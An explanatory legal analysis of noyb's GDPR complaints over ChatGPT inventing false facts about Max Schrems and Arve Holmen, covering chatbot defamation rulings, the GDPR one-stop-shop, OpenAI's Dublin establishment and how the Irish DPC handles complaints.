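According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, the taskforce agreed with OpenAI that the purpose of the processing is to train the language model, not to provide accurate information. OpenAI could build an argument on this, because how accurate the data must be depends on the purpose of the processing. But the taskforce also considered that people who read ChatGPT's answers may take made-up statements for fact, so it wanted OpenAI to give them "proper information" about how ChatGPT generates text.

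Global Relay quotes what this information should include: an explicit statement that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up". OpenAI's own notice is milder. The word "mistakes" suggests an occasional wrong date, and few readers would expect it to cover an invented murder trial. Even a better notice would not be enough. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* (2024) reports that the taskforce found OpenAI's transparency measures helpful for avoiding misunderstandings but insufficient to meet data accuracy standards.

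In the Munich case, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. LG München I answered that a company remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, and that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source. The same is true of ChatGPT. But the court also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a visible warning like OpenAI's might have helped Google somewhat.

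Two courts in 2025 disagreed about whether readers take a chatbot's statements as fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the court's reasoning that the journalist knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings and would not have believed the answer without checking. The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part and no damages that Walters could recover. It refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for releasing a system it knew would make errors, because nobody could operate a language model under that standard. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) mentions no appeal. On 23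 September 2025 the Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ruled against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Its chatbot Grok had wrongly posted on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the state. The court held that users give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts. The order is a preliminary injunction that xAI could challenge. The main proceedings were still pending when heise online's *LG Hamburg* appeared, and the legal database that published the order marks its finality as unknown. The courts also differed on who had to prove the case. Walters had to show what a careful publisher would have done, and he offered no evidence. In Hamburg, xAI had to show that Grok's claim was true, and it submitted nothing. Holmen's position is closer to Campact's, because the GDPR requires OpenAI to demonstrate that it took reasonable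 steps.

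## How both complaints reached the Irish regulator

noyb filed its complaints in Vienna and Oslo, but OpenAI has to demonstrate its compliance to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). In both cases noyb tried to keep the DPC from taking the lead. Its *Complaint* (2025) on Holmen's behalf contains the full argument, including the suggestion that OpenAI opened a Dublin office to benefit from the DPC's "protection by inaction".

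### How the one-stop-shop works

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, one lead supervisory authority oversees a company's cross-border processing, so a company that operates across Europe does not have to deal with a separate regulator in every country. This arrangement is called the one-stop-shop. The lead authority is the regulator in the country where the company has its main establishment, or its only establishment in Europe. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU or EEA. If a different European office decides why and how the company processes the data, and has the power to get those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead.

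People can complain to the lead authority directly or to their own national authority, which forwards the complaint and remains their contact. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, 67% of the cross-border complaints it leads on came through another country's authority. That authority keeps a say in the outcome as a "concerned" authority:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the concerned authorities.
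2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
3. The lead authority either revises its draft to meet the objections or refers them to the EDPB.
4. The EDPB settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority has to follow its ruling in the final decision.

If the authorities agree to dismiss a complaint, the authority that first received it issues the dismissal. Schrems could then go to court in Austria and Holmen in Norway, without having to sue in Dublin.

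An objection can also concern matters the lead authority never investigated. After earlier noyb complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the EDPB ordered the DPC to carry out new investigations. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB had no power to do this, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. So if the DPC dealt only with Schrems's access request and ignored the wrong date, the Austrian DSB could object, and the EDPB could order the DPC to investigate accuracy too.

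Norway takes part in this system although it is outside the EU. Datatilsynet can raise objections like any other authority and sits on the EDPB without a vote. If a dispute over Holmen's complaint reached the EDPB, Datatilsynet could argue its position but not help decide the outcome, even though it had received the complaint.

### OpenAI's move to Dublin

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, so any national authority could act against it. It opened its Dublin office on 13 September 2023. It then emailed users to say that OpenAI Ireland Limited would become the controller for people in the EEA and Switzerland on 15 February 2024 (ITPro, *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*). According to the law firm William Fry, the DPC became OpenAI's lead authority on that date, although earlier national investigations continued.

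OpenAI refused Schrems's request on 7 February 2024, eight days before the switch. Even by OpenAI's own account, the American company was still the controller then, which gave noyb an argument for keeping at least the access claim in Austria. But noyb did not file until 29 April, and OpenAI had still not fixed the problem behind the accuracy claim by then.

### Where OpenAI takes its decisions

noyb's main objection is that people in San Francisco, not Dublin, decide how the language model works. It says that an American company runs the model and that an American non-profit controls the whole group. The Dublin office, by contrast, was in a shared building that offers reduced rent to new businesses. noyb found only 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support. Lukasz Olejnik, who had complained about OpenAI in Poland, made the same point to ITPro when OpenAI announced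 the move, saying that the US headquarters makes "the actual substantial decisions about the designs".

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) gives noyb considerable support. The EDPB adopted it at the French authority's request on 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI's switch. It concluded that a company's European headquarters counts as a main establishment only if the people there decide why and how the company processes the data and have the power to carry out those decisions. If the company makes those decisions outside Europe, it has no main establishment for that processing, so the one-stop-shop should not apply and any national authority may act.

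The EDPB relied partly on the history of the GDPR. The European Commission's original proposal would have let a company have a main establishment in the EU even if it made no decisions there about the data, but the legislators removed that part. The EDPB also reasoned that the lead authority should be close to the people who can change the processing. An order to retrain ChatGPT would do little good if the managers in Dublin needed permission from San Francisco to carry it out.

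LinkedIn profiles are weak evidence of who makes decisions in a company. But under the opinion, the company, not noyb, must prove where decisions are made, for example through its records of processing, and authorities may challenge what it tells them. A privacy policy change that makes the Irish company the controller on paper would therefore not be enough.

However, the EDPB's opinion explicitly does not cover companies with a single establishment in Europe. The GDPR defines a controller's main establishment only where the controller has establishments in more than one member state, and Article 56 does not require a single establishment to take any decisions. If Dublin was OpenAI's only office in the EU when noyb complained, OpenAI could argue that the DPC is the lead authority even if OpenAI makes all its decisions in San Francisco.

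Oddly, that reading would give the benefit of a lead authority to a company with one sales office in Europe but not to a company with two, because neither of the two offices takes the decisions. The EDPB's reasons for wanting the lead authority close to the decision-makers apply just as much to the company with one office. Still, the wording favours OpenAI, and the opinion does not resolve the problem.

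### Choosing which company to complain about

noyb has a second line of defence for the Norwegian complaint. Even if the Irish company takes some decisions about the model, it would at most be a joint controller with the American companies. Article 26(3) allows a person to exercise their rights against each joint controller, and Holmen chose to complain only about OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco. noyb concludes that the Irish company is irrelevant to Datatilsynet's jurisdiction.

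This settles whom Holmen may complain about, but not which authority leads. OpenAI OpCo could itself have an establishment in Ireland, since a subsidiary can count as one. noyb's own argument supports this. noyb cites the *Google Spain* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a local advertising business was "inextricably linked" to Google's search engine, and says that the Dublin sales staff similarly bring in money for the American company. If so, the Dublin office looks like an establishment of OpenAI OpCo, and possibly its only one.

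noyb also points out that Italy's authority opened an inquiry into OpenAI's video generator, Sora, on 8 March 2024, after the switch, without using the one-stop-shop. That shows that one authority was not deterred by the Dublin office. But the EDPB notes that any authority can request information from a company while it is still unclear whether cross-border processing is taking place, so opening an inquiry does not amount to a finding on who leads.

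Finally, noyb says that Datatilsynet is competent because Holmen comes from Norway and ChatGPT's story was set there. An exception in Article 56(2) of the GDPR would fit this argument better than the general provisions noyb cites. It lets a national authority handle a complaint that substantially affects people only in its own country. A false story about one man in Trondheim could qualify, especially as noyb asks for changes only to results about him. But Datatilsynet would have had to inform the DPC, which would then have had three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself.

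### The two files

The DSB quickly decided that the complaint was a matter for Ireland. On 2 May 2024, three days after the filing, it asked noyb to add to its submissions. On 23 May, according to noyb's log of the case, it tried to broker a settlement with OpenAI and warned that if this failed it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI had its main establishment. It asked noyb to clarify its request not to apply the one-stop-shop only after that, on 13 June.

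On 22 June OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply to his access request, but noyb still considered the reply incomplete. A month later the DSB sent noyb a notice on settlement and gave it two weeks to object. The DSB apparently thought that OpenAI's reply might have resolved the dispute. The reply could have resolved at most the access claim, since sending Schrems more of his data would not stop ChatGPT from making up birth dates for him.

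On 22 July, the day of that notice, the DSB also ruled that noyb could not inspect a letter from OpenAI, although it had already sent noyb the full document. On 2 August it confirmed that the letter was not confidential. noyb responded three days later with several points on procedure and substance.

On 6 September the DSB found that the case was not for Austria alone to handle. The log contains only this conclusion and the earlier remark about the main establishment. It has no information on how the DSB applied the EDPB's test or whether OpenAI had offered evidence that people in Dublin make decisions about ChatGPT.

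The DPC moved the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it. The DPC says cases reach that stage once it has established that it is the right authority and that there may have been an infringement. So the transfer means the DPC accepted the case, but it is not a finding against OpenAI.

Holmen's complaint moved faster than the Austrian one. noyb filed it on 20 March 2025, and Datatilsynet confirmed receipt the same day and sent updates on 22 April and 9 May. By 30 June the DPC was writing to noyb as lead authority. noyb's log of the case doesn't include Datatilsynet's reasons for transferring the complaint. The DPC already had the Austrian complaint by that date, so Datatilsynet could have kept Holmen's only by disagreeing with both the DSB and the DPC.

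Only the authorities can refer a disagreement of that kind to the EDPB. Datatilsynet could also have used Article 66, which lets a concerned authority impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months in urgent cases. noyb had asked for a temporary restriction, but it would have struggled to show urgency after announcing that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer.

Neither complaint has produced a published decision. noyb still listed the Austrian complaint as pending on its *Artificial Intelligence* page in October 2026, and the Norwegian one as pending in its case log in November. The *Artificial Intelligence* page lists 20 complaints, and all except the Austrian one are against Meta or Twitter. Six of the complaints against Meta are marked as lost, and the rest of the 20 are pending.

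### What the DPC does with complaints

In 2025 the DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority and concluded 208. It concluded 43% more than in 2024, but the backlog still grew. About 400 of the 1,927 such complaints since the GDPR took effect in 2018 were open at the end of 2025.

Most complaints the DPC concludes end in a settlement. In 2025 it notified the other authorities of 163 amicable resolutions and issued only six formal decisions on individual cross-border complaints. A settlement can give a person what they asked for, but it leaves no ruling on the law. It would be a poor result for noyb, which wants the authorities to rule on how OpenAI ensures accuracy.

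The six decisions concerned access requests, deleted accounts and search results. The DPC issued four reprimands, one with an order to change policies, found no infringement in the other two cases, and imposed no fines. Its €530 million fine against TikTok that year came from a large-scale inquiry into data transfers to China. OpenAI is therefore more likely to receive a reprimand than the fine noyb wants, unless the DPC opens a wider inquiry.

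None of the decisions settled a dispute about accuracy. The closest concerned allegedly false information on a website hosted by Patreon. The DPC found that Patreon was not the controller for that website, and the complainant could not produce a copy of the erasure request.

The DPC has, however, explained its view of rectification in its annual report. It distinguishes opinions, such as a doctor's diagnosis, from matters of fact, which can be objectively proved true or false. A date of birth and a murder conviction are clearly matters of fact. The DPC says that organisations must rectify inaccurate data when the error becomes apparent, whether or not the person has asked. This position helps noyb, which did not invoke the individual right to rectification in either complaint.

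But the DPC adds that an organisation that cannot correct the data directly may, where appropriate, add a supplementary statement instead. OpenAI could use this to argue for a note next to Schrems's date of birth. A note would make little sense for Holmen, because few people would accept a false claim that they had been convicted of murder, even with a correction underneath.

The report's chapter on decisions and inquiries names no case against OpenAI, but it does not list all 87 statutory inquiries the DPC had open at the end of 2025. The DPC announced one inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok models. OpenAI appears in the chapter on supervision, the DPC's term for monitoring and advising companies outside complaints and inquiries. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant, the DPC reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment and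 asked for a technical demonstration. OpenAI then improved its explanations to users and released the product in the EU in July 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Supervision can lead companies to change their plans. On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train AI models on people's private messages after it intervened. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) names no companies and does not address accuracy. This supervision takes place between the regulator and the company, before or alongside a product launch. Schrems and Holmen have no part in it, and it does not resolve their complaints.

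### Authorities that acted themselves

Italy's data protection authority acted without waiting for the Irish regulator. It suspended ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 and told OpenAI in early 2024 that it suspected breaches of five GDPR articles. According to Global Relay, these included Article 5, which includes the accuracy principle. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

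The Polish authority opened an investigation in September 2023 after a complaint from Olejnik. ChatGPT had attributed works to him that he did not write. *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* recounts that Olejnik spent three months asking OpenAI what data it held on him and where the data came from, and never got an answer he could understand. At one point OpenAI tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating any data about him, which he had not asked for. OpenAI later told Schrems that this kind of block was its only option.

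Olejnik gave two reasons for not complaining in Ireland. First, he filed in August 2023, before the Dublin office opened. Second, he said the French authority had refused to treat a company's Irish entity as its main establishment because that entity "did not have decision-making powers". This is essentially noyb's argument about San Francisco. The Polish investigation was still open when the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce reported in May 2024.

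Both authorities started their investigations before 15 February 2024, and this timing probably mattered more than any difference in their legal views. Schrems could perhaps have complained about the overdue reply to his access request as early as January 2024. The DSB might then have kept his case, as the other authorities did with the older investigations.

### New deadlines that come too late

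The GDPR sets no deadline for a lead authority to finish an investigation. Under Article 78, a complainant can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or goes three months without updating them on it, but an authority can send updates for years without reaching a decision.

In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It gives authorities 15 months for a standard investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases, and 12 months for cases under a simplified procedure. According to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, the regulation also sets common rules for handling complaints, because differences between national procedures had added to the delays.

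The regulation has been in force since 1 January 2026 but covers only complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so its time limits do not apply to either of noyb's complaints. If the standard limit had applied from the day the Austrian complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit, it would have expired in April 2026.
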